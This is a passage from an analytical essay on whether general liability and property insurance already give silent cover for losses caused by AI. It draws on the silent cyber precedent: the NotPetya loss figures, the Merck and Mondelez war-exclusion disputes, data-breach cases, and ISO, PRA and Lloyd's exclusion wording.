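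His argument exposes a weakness in Abraham and Sharkey's optimism. Insurers may well sell AI cover, but businesses may not be able to afford it. Exclusions may also remove silent cover before affirmative cover has grown enough to replace it. If affirmative cover didn't reach the market until 2032, a shop whose 2027 policy excluded AI would have no cover for an AI loss that year.

The essay also gives little reason not to exclude AI. An insurer could agree with all of its predictions and still exclude AI from general liability policies to sell affirmative cover separately. Marsh has the stronger objection to that plan. If nobody can unbundle AI from the other causes of a loss, a separate AI policy will be as hard to apply to borderline losses as an AI exclusion. Affirmative wording inside existing policies, like CFC's, would satisfy both Marsh and the professors.

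### Fourteen AI risks and eight kinds of policy

A table in the Geneva Association's 2025 report appears to contradict Abraham and Sharkey. It sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance, and most of its 112 cells read "Excluded". CSIS calls it "the visualization of the retreat" and counts 90 excluded cells, 9 limited and 13 available. In the text version that Jia and colleagues published online, the numbers are 83, 19 and 10. Rearranged by risk, that version looks like this:

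| AI risk | Cover available under | Cover limited under |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty product or service that harms others | Professional and technology errors | Product liability |
| Copyright or trademark infringement | Media, intellectual property | Professional and technology errors, product liability, general liability, cyber |
| Patent infringement | Intellectual property | Media, cyber |
| Discrimination | Employment | Media, professional and technology errors, cyber |
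| Defamation | Media | General liability |
| Bodily injury | None | Product liability, general liability, cyber |
| Damage to tangible property | None | Product liability, general liability, cyber |
| Privacy and security breaches | Cyber | Professional and technology errors |
| Product recall | General liability | Intellectual property |
| Business interruption | Cyber | None |
| Breach of directors' or officers' duties | Directors and officers | None |
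| Loss of financial assets | None | None |
| Market manipulation | None | None |
| Autonomous weapon | None | None |

The full label on the negative cells is "Excluded, unless customised contingent liability added". It means that this kind of policy does not normally cover that kind of harm unless the insurer adds cover for it, not that an insurer has attached an AI exclusion. For example, an employment policy does not pay for patent infringement whether or not AI was involved. ABA Journal's *Mind Your Business* explains that even the broadest general liability, media and professional policies almost always exclude patent infringement, which is why businesses buy intellectual property insurance.

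Counting the excluded cells is a bad way to measure how much AI risk is uninsured. Suppose each of the 14 risks were covered in full by exactly one of the eight kinds of policy. A business that bought all eight would have no gaps, yet 98 of the 112 cells, or 88%, would still be marked "Excluded".

The table is also too old to show a retreat that began in 2025. Jia and colleagues adapted it from a 2023 fact sheet by the broker Aon, hosted on the website of Britain's Food and Drink Federation (FDF, 2023). ISO published its generative AI exclusions two years later. Aon described the table as "common coverage starting points" and hoped the gaps would encourage businesses to press insurers for broader and clearer cover. A sentence just before the table is better evidence of a retreat. In it, Jia and colleagues report that many existing policies "are starting to exclude Gen AI risks", though they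 don't say how many.

Eleven of the 14 risks have at least limited cover under one or more of the eight policies. The other three are loss of financial assets, market manipulation and autonomous weapons. The first requires a crime policy, which is not among the eight, and few businesses need insurance for the other two. Several other rows, such as business interruption, concern a company's own losses, but Abraham and Sharkey's claim is about liability to other people.

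Read this way, the table mostly supports them. Each kind of insurance covers its own kind of harm, which can involve AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* describes the same pattern. AI claims fall under professional, employment, directors' or general liability policies, depending on how the business was using the system. The insurer Chubb also tells customers, in its guide to AI for risk managers, that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once, and lists cyber, crime, professional, media, directors' and general liability insurance. Chubb has asked states to approve AI exclusions, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much its policies already cover.

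The table is less reassuring for a small business that has only a CGL policy. It marks general liability cover as available for one risk, product recall, and limited for four: copyright or trademark infringement, defamation, bodily injury and property damage. The product recall entry is probably a mistake or a special case, because the standard CGL policy excludes recall costs. CSIS describes cover for bodily injury and property damage as available, but the table marks it only as limited.

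The broadest ISO form also excludes roughly those four harms when generative AI causes them, so a business whose insurer attached it would have very little AI cover left under its CGL policy. Abraham and Sharkey can be right about the insurance market as a whole even if a particular shop has no cover for its chatbot.

### The reply that nobody paid for the cover

Insurers could concede that silent cover exists but argue that it can't last because nobody has paid for it. Lawyers have made this argument more directly than carriers have. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) recalls that silent cyber forced insurers to confront "unintended, unpriced coverage" and argues that the same is now happening with AI, faster than insurers can adapt their policies and the questions they ask customers. Greenberg's remark that underwriters had not contemplated AI liability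 is the closest a carrier has come to making this argument.

Existing premiums already allow for mistakes that AI makes in place of people. If Studer is right that AI mostly causes familiar kinds of losses in new ways, those premiums may cover a good part of the cost, although an insurer can't keep paying for losses it hasn't charged for.

Shumaker advises policyholders, but it makes the insurers' best argument against this view, which is that a chatbot may give thousands of customers the same bad answer, whereas an employee's bad email reaches only one. Suppose an employee at a garden centre gives one customer the wrong instructions for mixing a pesticide, and the customer is hurt. If the shop's chatbot gives the same instructions to 2,000 customers and one in a hundred is hurt, the insurer faces 20 claims. The type of injury is familiar, but the premium did not allow for 20 claims. Studer's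 categories sort losses by type but do not indicate how many to expect. Doyle wants to understand how the risks aggregate, which suggests that Marsh knows this.

Even where the cover is unpriced, an insurer can start charging for it at the next renewal instead of excluding it. Paul Lloyd, in his contribution to the Geneva Association report, notes that insurers created specialised policies for some new technologies and gradually folded the risks of others into existing policies.

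Keeping AI in standard policies would matter most to small businesses. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, over 70% of medium-sized and large firms were willing to pay at least 10% more for generative AI cover, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms were. If insurers move AI into a separate policy, many small firms will probably go without cover. Keeping it in the standard policy would spread the cost of occasional chatbot errors across every customer's premium, including those of businesses that have never used a chatbot.

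## How large the silent cyber losses were and whether they were unpriced

The argument from precedent assumes that silent cyber losses were large and that insurers had charged nothing for the risk. Most of the evidence comes from one attack, the NotPetya malware of June 2017. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which uses silent cyber as its model for silent AI, traces the concept to that attack.

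### The NotPetya attack

Companies doing business in Ukraine used a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. Attackers broke into its developer's systems and hid a back door in the program's routine updates. The US drug maker Merck received those updates through a server in Ukraine, according to an internal report that appears in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court.

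On 27 June the malware began encrypting files and leaving computers unusable. Victims saw a ransom demand and some paid within hours, but most users could not recover their data. The malware infected about 10,000 machines on Merck's network in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck said the infection took factories offline and disrupted its research and sales.

NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the largest oil producer. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* nevertheless attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence. It puts the harm inside Ukraine, the intended target, at $560 million. The usual estimate of worldwide damage is $10 billion, so if both figures are right, about 94% of the damage occurred outside Ukraine.

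The $10 billion figure is only a rough guide. Garrie and Rosen (2019) attribute it to the US Department of Homeland Security. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (July 2019) gives the same figure in a list of 12 attacks since 1999 that each caused at least $500 million in economic losses. It cites Verisk's own research as the source.

NotPetya comes fourth on that list, well behind the Mydoom and Sobig worms, which caused $38 billion and $37 billion in damage. Verisk found that only two of the 12 attacks, NotPetya and WannaCry, had caused meaningful losses for the insurance industry. WannaCry, also in 2017, cost insurers $50 million to $60 million out of $4 billion in damage. Verisk's *PCS Global Cyber* attributes this low cost to waiting periods, since many policies pay for business interruption only after it has lasted a set time. NotPetya hit larger companies, whose property insurance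 covered long shutdowns.

### How Property Claim Services counted the insured loss

The most often repeated figures come from Property Claim Services (PCS), which estimated that insured losses were $3 billion and that about 90% of them were silent. PCS estimates the insurance industry's losses from disasters and belongs to ISO, the Verisk unit that later drafted the standard AI exclusions.

When PCS expects a cyber event to cost the industry at least $250 million, it asks participating insurers and reinsurers which companies have suffered losses, which kinds of policy are affected and how much they expect to pay in the end. It combines the answers into separate estimates for affirmative and silent cyber losses, then repeats the survey every quarter until the estimates settle. Once an event is closed, PCS keeps only the industry totals, so outsiders can't check the individual claims behind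 them.

Estimates of the insured loss from NotPetya rose as claims developed. PCS's informal figure was $2.7 billion in May 2018 (Gallin 2018, *Silent cyber drives Petya loss to $2.7 billion, says PCS*). By November the estimate had passed $3 billion, roughly 90% of it silent (Evans 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*). Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* later put it just below $3.3 billion. According to Verisk's July 2019 paper, about 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies without affirmative cyber cover. That is consistent with a 90% silent share, because PCS had also seen small claims under professional liability and kidnap and ransom policies.

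Taking the $10 billion and $3.3 billion figures at face value, the cost was divided roughly as follows:

| Who bore the cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| The companies themselves | $6.7 billion |
| Merck's property insurers | $1.75 billion |
| Insurers of other companies, under policies that were not cyber policies | $1.2 billion |
| Cyber insurers | $0.3 billion |

The largest share of the losses was uninsured. Verisk's *PCS Global Risk Loss Report 2017* gives the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx as examples of businesses that had large losses and no cyber cover. FedEx lost about $1 billion.

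PCS's figure of $1.75 billion for Merck is probably too high. That was the most Merck's property policies could pay, though Artemis reported that the figure was expected to rise further. Merck had to bear the first $150 million itself, so its loss would have had to reach $1.9 billion for the policies to pay that much. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Merck was claiming $1.3 billion, and Cybersecurity Dive later put the claim at $1.4 billion.

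Replacing PCS's figure for Merck with the $1.4 billion that Merck claimed would lower the total by $350 million, or by $500 million if the claim included the part of the loss that Merck had to bear. The insured loss would still be close to $3 billion, and the silent share, as PCS defines it, would be a little under 90%. The usual figures are therefore reasonable estimates of what insurers stood to lose. Insurers may eventually have paid less, because the biggest disputes ended in settlements.

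### A small loss for the industry and a big one for a few accounts

US property and casualty insurers collected more than $500 billion in premiums in 2017. The whole $3.3 billion loss was less than 0.7% of that, and US insurers didn't bear all of it, because the loss was worldwide and Merck's insurers included European companies and syndicates at Lloyd's of London.

Tom Johansmeyer, who then helped run PCS, called the total "a drop in the bucket" for insurers of natural catastrophes (Johansmeyer, in *Silent cyber in Petya loss shows need for dead cat trades*). PCS had recorded 57 catastrophes costing insurers more than $1 billion each in the US and Canada since the start of 2008, or about one every two months. Johansmeyer had no obvious reason to play the loss down, since his article was sponsored content arguing that insurers needed a way to trade silent cyber losses, using an index that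 PCS was building.

He thought the individual losses might matter more than the total, since the industry probably hadn't seen them coming. Two companies accounted for more than 80% of the insured loss, according to Verisk, and without them the loss would have resembled "a particularly nasty single-state hailstorm". Merck accounted for about $2 billion, including $250 million under a separate cyber policy. If Merck had not used M.E.Doc, NotPetya, the best-known example of silent cyber, would have cost insurers about $1.3 billion.

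Even Merck's loss was spread across many insurers. Eight were still disputing the claim when it reached the appeals court, with $699 million of cover at stake, an average of about $87 million each. That is a large claim on one customer's policy, but a big property insurer expects to pay claims of that size after a major factory fire.

The PCS total leaves out other silent cyber losses because PCS tracks losses at a single company only if they fall under cyber policies. For example, it excluded the 2017 computer outages at Delta and British Airways because the airlines were trying to recover the money through other insurance, such as property and general liability. The true cost of silent cyber was therefore higher than the NotPetya figure, but nobody has published a full count of such claims, so the difference is unknown. The available evidence suggests that the losses were large on a few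 accounts but not for the industry as a whole.

### What Merck's and Mondelez's policies covered

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies for the year from June 2017. Such policies cover any physical loss or damage to property except what they specifically exclude. If the policies had contained only that wording, Merck would have had silent cyber cover, and its lawyers would have had to persuade a court that scrambled data counts as physical damage.

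Each of Merck's policies defined physical loss or damage to include "any destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". Each also had a clause, headed "Computer Systems—Non Physical Damage", that covered lost income and extra expenses if Merck's data processing equipment failed as "the direct result of a malicious act directed at the named insured".

The first clause made an exception for problems with how computer systems recognise dates, so its drafters had evidently thought about which computer losses to cover and which to leave out.

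The insurers did not dispute that the policies covered corrupted data and software, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Lessons from Merck v. Ace*. They relied on an exclusion for damage caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its military or its agents. Their cyber consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Most of the insurers denied the claim in August 2018, less than three weeks after Merck sued.

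In court, the insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government act that shows ill will or a desire to harm. A trial judge rejected this in December 2021, and the Appellate Division agreed in May 2023. The appeals court read the exclusion as requiring military action and held that a cyber attack on a maker of accounting software did not qualify, regardless of who ordered it. It relied on the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and on a line of cases going back to the First World War, in which no court had applied such an exclusion to anything similar.

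The court had no objection to exclusions for risks that insurers can't price. In an earlier ruling on claims by Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange, which it quoted, it had said that war exclusions exist because the risks are "impossible to evaluate" and premiums do not allow for them. Greenberg and Lam have given much the same reason for excluding AI. But Merck's insurers were applying wording from the 1950s to a modern attack. The trial judge noted that they knew cyber attacks were becoming more common and "did nothing to change the language". A group of insurance law scholars told the appeals court that wording to exclude or limit cyber losses had been readily available.

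The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before oral argument. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The $700 million still in dispute was the court's figure for policy limits, just under 40% of the $1.75 billion available. News stories often compare it with Merck's $1.4 billion claim, which wrongly suggests that half the claim was unresolved. Many other insurers had already settled for sums the court did not disclose.

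Mondelez, the owner of Cadbury and Nabisco, had a smaller dispute of the same kind. It sued Zurich in Illinois in October 2018 after the insurer refused a $100 million claim. According to Risk Management's *War Risk Exclusions Threaten Cyber Coverage* (2019), Mondelez alleged that NotPetya had permanently disabled 1,700 servers and about 24,000 laptops. Its all-risk property policy covered physical loss or damage to data, programs and software, including damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", which is close to a definition of malware. Zurich also relied on a war exclusion. The insurance data company Zywave records that the two sides settled in October 2022 without a court ruling on the exclusion.

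Neither company's cover was silent under the ordinary definition, because these policies covered corrupted data and malicious acts against computers. Merck's law firm, Covington (2023), says the policies "expressly cover cyber losses". Neither of the clauses the court quoted uses the word "cyber", but the meaning is the same. The war exclusion, however, did not mention cyber attacks.

PCS appears to have counted a loss as silent whenever it fell on a policy outside the cyber market. Evans makes the same assumption when he writes that the policies "were never explicitly designed to cover cyber attacks". By PCS's figures, Merck's policies, which expressly covered damage to data, account for $1.75 billion, or almost 60% of the roughly $3 billion in NotPetya losses that PCS called silent. Most of the policy wording behind the other $1.2 billion is not public. Mondelez's policy was not silent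 in the strict sense, but some of the others may have been.

The industry's looser use of the term still has some merit. Ward, a cyber expert, told Insurance Journal in 2020 that dedicated cyber insurance differs fundamentally from "either silent cyber or partial coverage grants" (*Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya*). In his view, NotPetya exposed the danger of selling "a half-baked cyber coverage grant inside of some other policy". A property underwriter could have agreed to the data clauses while thinking mainly about fires and storms. Ward's description fits Merck and Mondelez much better than "silent" does, and it leads to a different lesson, which is that their insurers had offered to cover a new risk without working out how much of it they were taking on.

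The comparison with AI is weaker because Merck's policy expressly covered its data, whereas a silent AI policy does not expressly cover anything a chatbot does.

### Data breaches under general liability policies

CGL policies are a better parallel, because the main AI exclusions amend them and their wording did not mention hackers. In the 2010s, businesses that had lost control of customers' data tried to claim under Coverage B. Besides defamation, it usually covers "oral or written publication, in any manner" of material that invades someone's privacy. Insurers had written this with printed and broadcast material in mind, and courts had to decide whether a data breach counted as publication.

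Zurich won the first big case, against Sony. Hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation network in April 2011 and exposed the personal information of tens of millions of users, who filed more than 50 class actions. Sony's policy used ISO's standard 2006 wording, according to CLM, a magazine for claims professionals. In February 2014 a New York trial judge ruled that the policy covered only publication by the policyholder, not by hackers. The judge said the cover "cannot be expanded to include third-party acts", Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

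Sony appealed, but the two companies settled in 2015 before the appeals court ruled. Linda Kornfeld, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Insurance Journal (2015) that the decision should now remain an "outlier". She had an interest in saying so, but federal appeals courts later sided with policyholders.

In the next case, Portal Healthcare, a medical records company, had allegedly left confidential hospital records online for more than four months where anyone could open them without a password. Two patients found their own records through an internet search and sued. Portal's policy covered electronic publication of material about a person's private life. Its insurer, Travelers, argued that nobody had published anything, and there was no evidence that any outsider had read the records. In April 2016 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that making the records available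 online was enough to require Travelers to defend the lawsuit.

The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Fourth Circuit Affirms Insurance Coverage for Cyber Claim Under CGL Policy* (2016), placed the ruling in a "small but growing" group of cases that found coverage for cyber claims in traditional policies. But the ruling conflicted with at least two state court decisions, one of them from Connecticut's highest court, according to Halloran Sage's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Duty to Defend Cyber Claim Under CGL Policy* (2016).

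The case of Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos, went further than Portal because thieves had taken the data. An unauthorized program on its payment devices copied customers' card details between May 2014 and December 2015. Visa and Mastercard charged the payment processor, Paymentech, about $20 million for the resulting losses, and Paymentech sued Landry's to recover it. The Insurance Company of the State of Pennsylvania refused to defend Landry's under its CGL policies, and a trial court agreed with the insurer for much the same reason as the judge in Sony's case.

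The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in July 2021. It gave "publication" its broadest meaning, which includes exposing information to view. On that reading, Landry's published the card details by exposing them to the hackers, and the hackers published them again by using them to make purchases. Thompson Coe's *The Fifth Circuit Significantly Expands the Interpretation of Publication* objects that this stretches the word beyond what earlier courts recognised. The firm is not neutral, since one of its partners wrote a brief for the insurers' trade association asking the court to reconsider. But the objection shows how far silent cover can extend when courts resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour.

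Portal and Landry's each won only the right to have their insurer defend them in court. In US law, an insurer generally has to defend a lawsuit if the allegations might fall within the policy, even if it later turns out to owe nothing for damages. The Fifth Circuit compared the policy with Paymentech's complaint and did not decide whether the insurer had to pay any of the $20 million (Justia's *U.S. 5th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*). A long defence can be expensive, but these cases do not show CGL insurers paying anything close to the sums in the NotPetya disputes.

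They do support two of the carriers' other points. Insurers could not be sure what their silent policies covered, because courts in different places answered almost the same question differently. The answers also came late. The Fifth Circuit ruled more than five years after the Landry's breach ended, long after the insurer could have repriced those policies.

A chatbot that reveals one customer's medical history to another would raise the same question about publication. The business would probably have a stronger claim than Sony did, because its own system, not a hacker, would have disclosed the information. Travelers, which lost to Portal, is one of the insurers that have asked states to approve AI exclusions. It has not publicly connected its request to the Portal ruling, though that ruling would be a more relevant reason for an AI exclusion than NotPetya.

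### Whether insurers had charged for the risk

The data clauses in Merck's policies don't prove that anyone had priced a loss like NotPetya, because an insurer can cover a risk on purpose and still charge far too little for it. Proving it either way would require the underwriters' files. The Appellate Division didn't need to decide how the insurers had calculated Merck's premium, because the case depended on the meaning of the exclusion.

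The court said that an all-risks policy extends to "risks not usually contemplated", and cited an earlier decision that insurers selling such policies should expect courts to read their exclusions narrowly and should set their premiums to match. The premium is therefore supposed to include something for losses the insurer did not foresee. An insurer's complaint that it had not contemplated a particular kind of damage is weaker under an all-risks policy than under one that lists what it covers.

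Property insurers also had plenty of warning. Verisk's list includes ten costly computer attacks before 2017, and Merck's insurers had agreed to wording about malicious acts. Insurers probably expected isolated incidents, such as an employee wiping a server or a virus shutting one factory. NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of machines at one company while also disabling machines at others around the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) concluded from NotPetya that cyber risk, and the potential for losses to build up across many policies, were greater than people had recognised.

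The best-known estimate of unpriced exposure came four years later, in October 2021. The risk modelling company CyberCube, the credit rating agency AM Best and the broker Aon calculated that US commercial property insurers and their reinsurers could face $12.5 billion in silent cyber losses, according to Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). This was a model's projection for a year so bad that it is expected only once a century, and it covered only losses without physical damage.

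Of the $12.5 billion, $3 billion came from catastrophes. The other $9.5 billion came from smaller, ordinary losses, which suggests that NotPetya is not typical of what silent cyber would cost even in a bad year. The three organisations called the total "relatively low" compared with natural catastrophes, but they were concerned because these exposures were "often unpriced or unaccounted for". That wording is more cautious than the article's opening statement that underwriters had not priced them. CyberCube sells cyber risk models to insurers, so it also had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

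The evidence suggests that property insurers had underpriced cyber risk. Merck's and Mondelez's insurers had agreed in writing to cover damage to data and were collecting premiums for those policies, so "unpriced" would overstate the problem. The word better describes cyber risk in the CGL policies that Sony and Landry's relied on, because their wording about publication gave underwriters no reason to think about hackers. It also largely fits AI risk in silent CGL policies. But the known cyber losses under CGL policies were small, and almost none of the $3 billion in losses that makes the precedent persuasive came from those policies.

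## How insurers and regulators ended silent cyber cover

Insurers had ways to exclude computer losses long before NotPetya. ISO began removing electronic data from the standard CGL policy in 2001. According to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), an insurance broker's guide, the virus exclusions that London property insurers commonly used also date from January 2001. Merck's property policies still covered damage to data in 2017 because they didn't contain such an exclusion.

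Two separate efforts put cyber wording into most policies. In the US, ISO offered insurers increasingly broad exclusions over more than 20 years. In London, the insurance regulator and then Lloyd's pressed insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

Lyons describes the industry's response as "a multitude of cyber exclusions" and a booming market in separate cyber policies. Insurance Insider suggests that, of the industry's responses to cyber risk, explicitly affirming cover may suit AI best.

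### ISO's general liability forms from 2001 to 2023

In the CGL edition that insurers began using in December 2001, ISO added the statement that "electronic data is not tangible property" to the definition of property damage, as IRMI's *The 2001 ISO CGL Revision* explains. Under this wording, if a plumber caused a leak that ruined a client's server, the plumber's insurer would pay for the machine but not for the customer records stored on it. The revision also extended Coverage B to online advertising, so a business accused of copying a competitor's slogan on its website had much the same protection as one accused of doing so in a newspaper.

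ISO went further in December 2004 with an exclusion for damages arising out of lost, corrupted or inaccessible data. IRMI's *The 2004 ISO CGL Policy* questioned whether the 2001 wording had left anything for this exclusion to remove. The 2001 wording might still have covered a claim from someone whose computer worked but was useless without its data. Insurers that wanted to cover data losses could use an endorsement, CG 04 37, or a separate coverage form, CG 00 65.

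These changes dealt with damage to data and left in place Coverage B's protection for publishing private material, which is why Sony and Landry's could make their claims. In 2013 ISO introduced an optional endorsement that deleted this protection. Three exclusions for data breaches followed on 1 May 2014. Ron Beiderman of ISO said in Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014) that by mid-June insurers could use them in 53 of 54 US jurisdictions, all but Maryland.

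| ISO change | Date | What it removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised CGL policy | December 2001 | Damage to data itself | Damage to hardware and other physical property |
| Revised CGL policy | December 2004 | Damages arising out of lost, corrupted or inaccessible data | Privacy claims under Coverage B |
| Revised CGL policy | April 2013 | Nothing more on data | Restored cover for bodily injury caused by data loss |
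| CG 21 06 | May 2014 | Claims under Coverages A and B over access to or disclosure of confidential information, plus data losses | Bodily injury caused by data loss |
| CG 21 07 | May 2014 | The same as CG 21 06, and bodily injury caused by data loss | Physical harm that involved neither confidential information nor lost data |
| CG 21 08 | May 2014 | Claims over confidential information under Coverage B only | Coverage A as it stood |
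| CG 40 35 | December 2023 | All injury or damage arising out of a cyber incident | Injuries from accidental computer failures |

CG 21 06 and CG 21 07 differ in how they treat bodily injury. Trischan's *Cover for Cyber and Data* gives the example of an electrician who damages the data in a computer that controls medical equipment, injuring a patient. The electrician's insurer would still pay for the injury under CG 21 06 but not under CG 21 07. ISO had put this cover back into the basic policy only a year earlier, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013). ISO also made CG 21 06 the default. The consumer group United Policyholders, in *Guidance for Businesses on Buying Cyber Liability Insurance*, describes it as mandatory unless the insurer used one of the other two.

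CG 40 35 removed much of the remaining cover. It defines a cyber incident as unauthorized access to a computer system, malicious code, or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops working. *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* (Karg, 2026) describes a shift from the "type of information lost" to the "cause of the loss itself". In 2021, a hacker reportedly tried to add a dangerous amount of lye to the water supply of a town near Tampa. If residents had fallen ill, a CGL policy with CG 21 06 attached might have paid, but Trischan points out that one with CG 40 35 would pay nothing.

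ISO again offered alternatives to the exclusion. CG 04 25 and CG 04 95 cover injury and damage from cyber incidents up to separate limits. An insurer following ISO's programme had to attach either the exclusion or one of these, so it could no longer leave cyber incidents unaddressed. ISO extended the same choice to insurers writing small-business policies from January 2024, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Businessowners Cyber, Data Privacy and Electronic Data Endorsements Analyses Part One* (2024). Trischan expected the 2026 revision of the CGL policy to put the exclusion in the basic text. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2026) lists that revision for policies written from 1 October 2026 in 48 jurisdictions.

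"Mandatory" has a limited meaning here because no insurer has to follow ISO's programme. In July 2014 Beiderman said ISO could not tell "how, if at all," insurers were using the data-breach exclusions. Twelve years later, Verisk's Joe Lam gave almost the same answer about the AI exclusions. The Landry's case suggests that adoption can be slow. The card thefts began in May 2014, the month the exclusions took effect. Seven years later the insurer was still arguing about the meaning of "publication", presumably because the policies had no data-breach exclusion.

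Beiderman also denied that ISO had been slow. He said it tried not to respond before an issue was "more fully developed", because waiting let it tailor its response. ISO published its generative AI exclusions, however, while there were still few claims. That spares insurers some of the delay they experienced with cyber, but by Beiderman's reasoning it also makes the wording harder to get right. Some states objected that insurers' AI filings were too broad or defined generative AI poorly, which is the kind of problem he had in mind.

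### The UK regulator's guidance and the Lloyd's rule

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, reviewed their cyber exposure between October 2015 and June 2016. It consulted on draft guidance in November 2016, according to Kennedys' *The management of cyber underwriting risk*, and published the final statement, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), on 5 July 2017. The NotPetya attack eight days earlier had made the problem more urgent, but the PRA had already identified it.

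The PRA told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. It suggested three ways: charge more and offer explicit cover, exclude the risk, or set a specific limit on it. Insurers could even offer the cover for free, provided the board had confirmed that the possible losses had been properly assessed and that the company could tolerate them. The PRA wrote that it was "not a pricing regulator". It wanted insurers and their customers to know what the insurers had promised to pay.

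Insurers were slow to address silent cyber. Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating silent cyber in 2019* reports that a 2018 survey found they still had more to do, which they blamed on difficult market conditions, broker pressure, and a lack of data, models and expertise. The PRA replied in January 2019 that these obstacles were not "insurmountable" and asked for action plans by the middle of the year.

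Lloyd's then required every policy in its market to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. It announced the rule on 4 July 2019 in Market Bulletin Y5258, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019). The rule applied to accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks.

The first deadline was 1 January 2020, for policies covering a customer's own property. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a share of a whole book of policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. A property policy had to comply when it started or renewed, so a one-year policy that began in December 2019 could stay silent on cyber risk until December 2020. The London rule also covered US property insurance, so it affected some American companies even though no US regulator had adopted it.

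In countries where insurers could not legally change their policy wording, Lloyd's required them to assume that those policies covered cyber losses when adding up their exposure. Local courts would still decide what the policies covered. The rule helped Lloyd's insurers measure their risk but did not clarify the customer's policy.

### What the model clauses took away

Lloyd's left the wording to its insurers. The Lloyd's Market Association, their trade body, published four model clauses in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019) on 13 November 2019, seven weeks before the deadline. LMA5400 and LMA5401 were for property insurance, and LMA5402 and LMA5403 were for marine. The association described all its model clauses as "purely illustrative", so insurers could write their own.

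Both property clauses exclude damage from malicious attacks and from accidental computer failures, but LMA5400 restores a little of the cover. Suppose an industrial bakery's oven overheats and burns down the building. Under LMA5400, the bakery could claim if a software error caused the fire, but not if a hacker did. Under LMA5401, it could not claim in either case. Matching wording in a contract document on the Dutch procurement site TenderNed confirms LMA5400's distinction between the two causes.

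BMS explains that the older London clauses had covered a fire or explosion caused by a virus, whether or not someone had introduced the virus on purpose. Some customers therefore lost cover that their policies had expressly given them. BMS warned that a company could now have no insurance for a large fire caused by a cyber attack. BMS sells insurance to fill that gap, but its reading of the clauses is sound.

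LMA5400 provides slightly more cover for data than LMA5401. It pays to repair damaged storage equipment and copy data from back-ups, but not to recreate data that no longer exist anywhere. BMS gives the example of Maersk, which lost almost all its data, including back-ups, to NotPetya. LMA5401 does not pay to restore data even after an ordinary fire or storm.

These clauses also apply to more AI failures than ISO's cyber exclusion, CG 40 35, does. A damaging error by a factory's AI control system could count as an accidental computer failure under LMA5400, but it would count as a cyber incident under CG 40 35 only if someone had gained unauthorized access, introduced malicious code or launched a denial-of-service attack.

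### New York's guidance and Lloyd's rule on state-backed attacks

The New York Department of Financial Services says it was the first American regulator to issue guidance on cyber insurance. It published its Cyber Insurance Risk Framework on 4 February 2021, more than a year after the first Lloyd's deadline. The framework set out seven practices for insurers that sold cyber cover. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *NYDFS Issues Cyber Insurance Risk Framework for Regulated Entities* (2021) reports that the department also wanted insurers that did not sell cyber cover to evaluate and reduce their silent risk.

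New York's advice on wording resembled the Lloyd's rule. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the department encouraged insurers to make clear whether any policy that might face a cyber claim covered or excluded it. The department named general liability, product liability, errors and omissions, and burglary and theft insurance as places where silent risk could exist. But it set no deadline like the one at Lloyd's. Kennedys' *Breaking down New York's Department of Financial Services' new cyber insurance framework* quotes the department as calling the framework "best practices".

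In 2022 Lloyd's issued another bulletin, Y5381, which required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A later bulletin, Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings*, explains that such attacks may be meant to disrupt whole countries and so cause widespread failures. The requirement limited affirmative cover, because standalone cyber policies had always covered cyber losses explicitly. A company that moved its cyber cover from a property policy to a standalone one may therefore not be covered for another attack like NotPetya, depending on the clause its insurer chose.

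### How the AI process differs

| | Cyber in US general liability | Cyber at Lloyd's | Generative AI in US general liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted first | ISO | The PRA, followed by Lloyd's | Insurers, which asked ISO for wording |
| Was action compulsory? | No, though from 2023 ISO's own programme required a choice | Yes | No |
| Could insurers affirm cover? | Yes, with ISO forms | Yes, with model clauses or their own | Yes, with their own wording |
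| How long did it take? | 22 years from the first data wording to CG 40 35 | About six years from the PRA's review to the last planned phase | About three years from ChatGPT's release to the January 2026 date on ISO's forms, with adoption still unclear |

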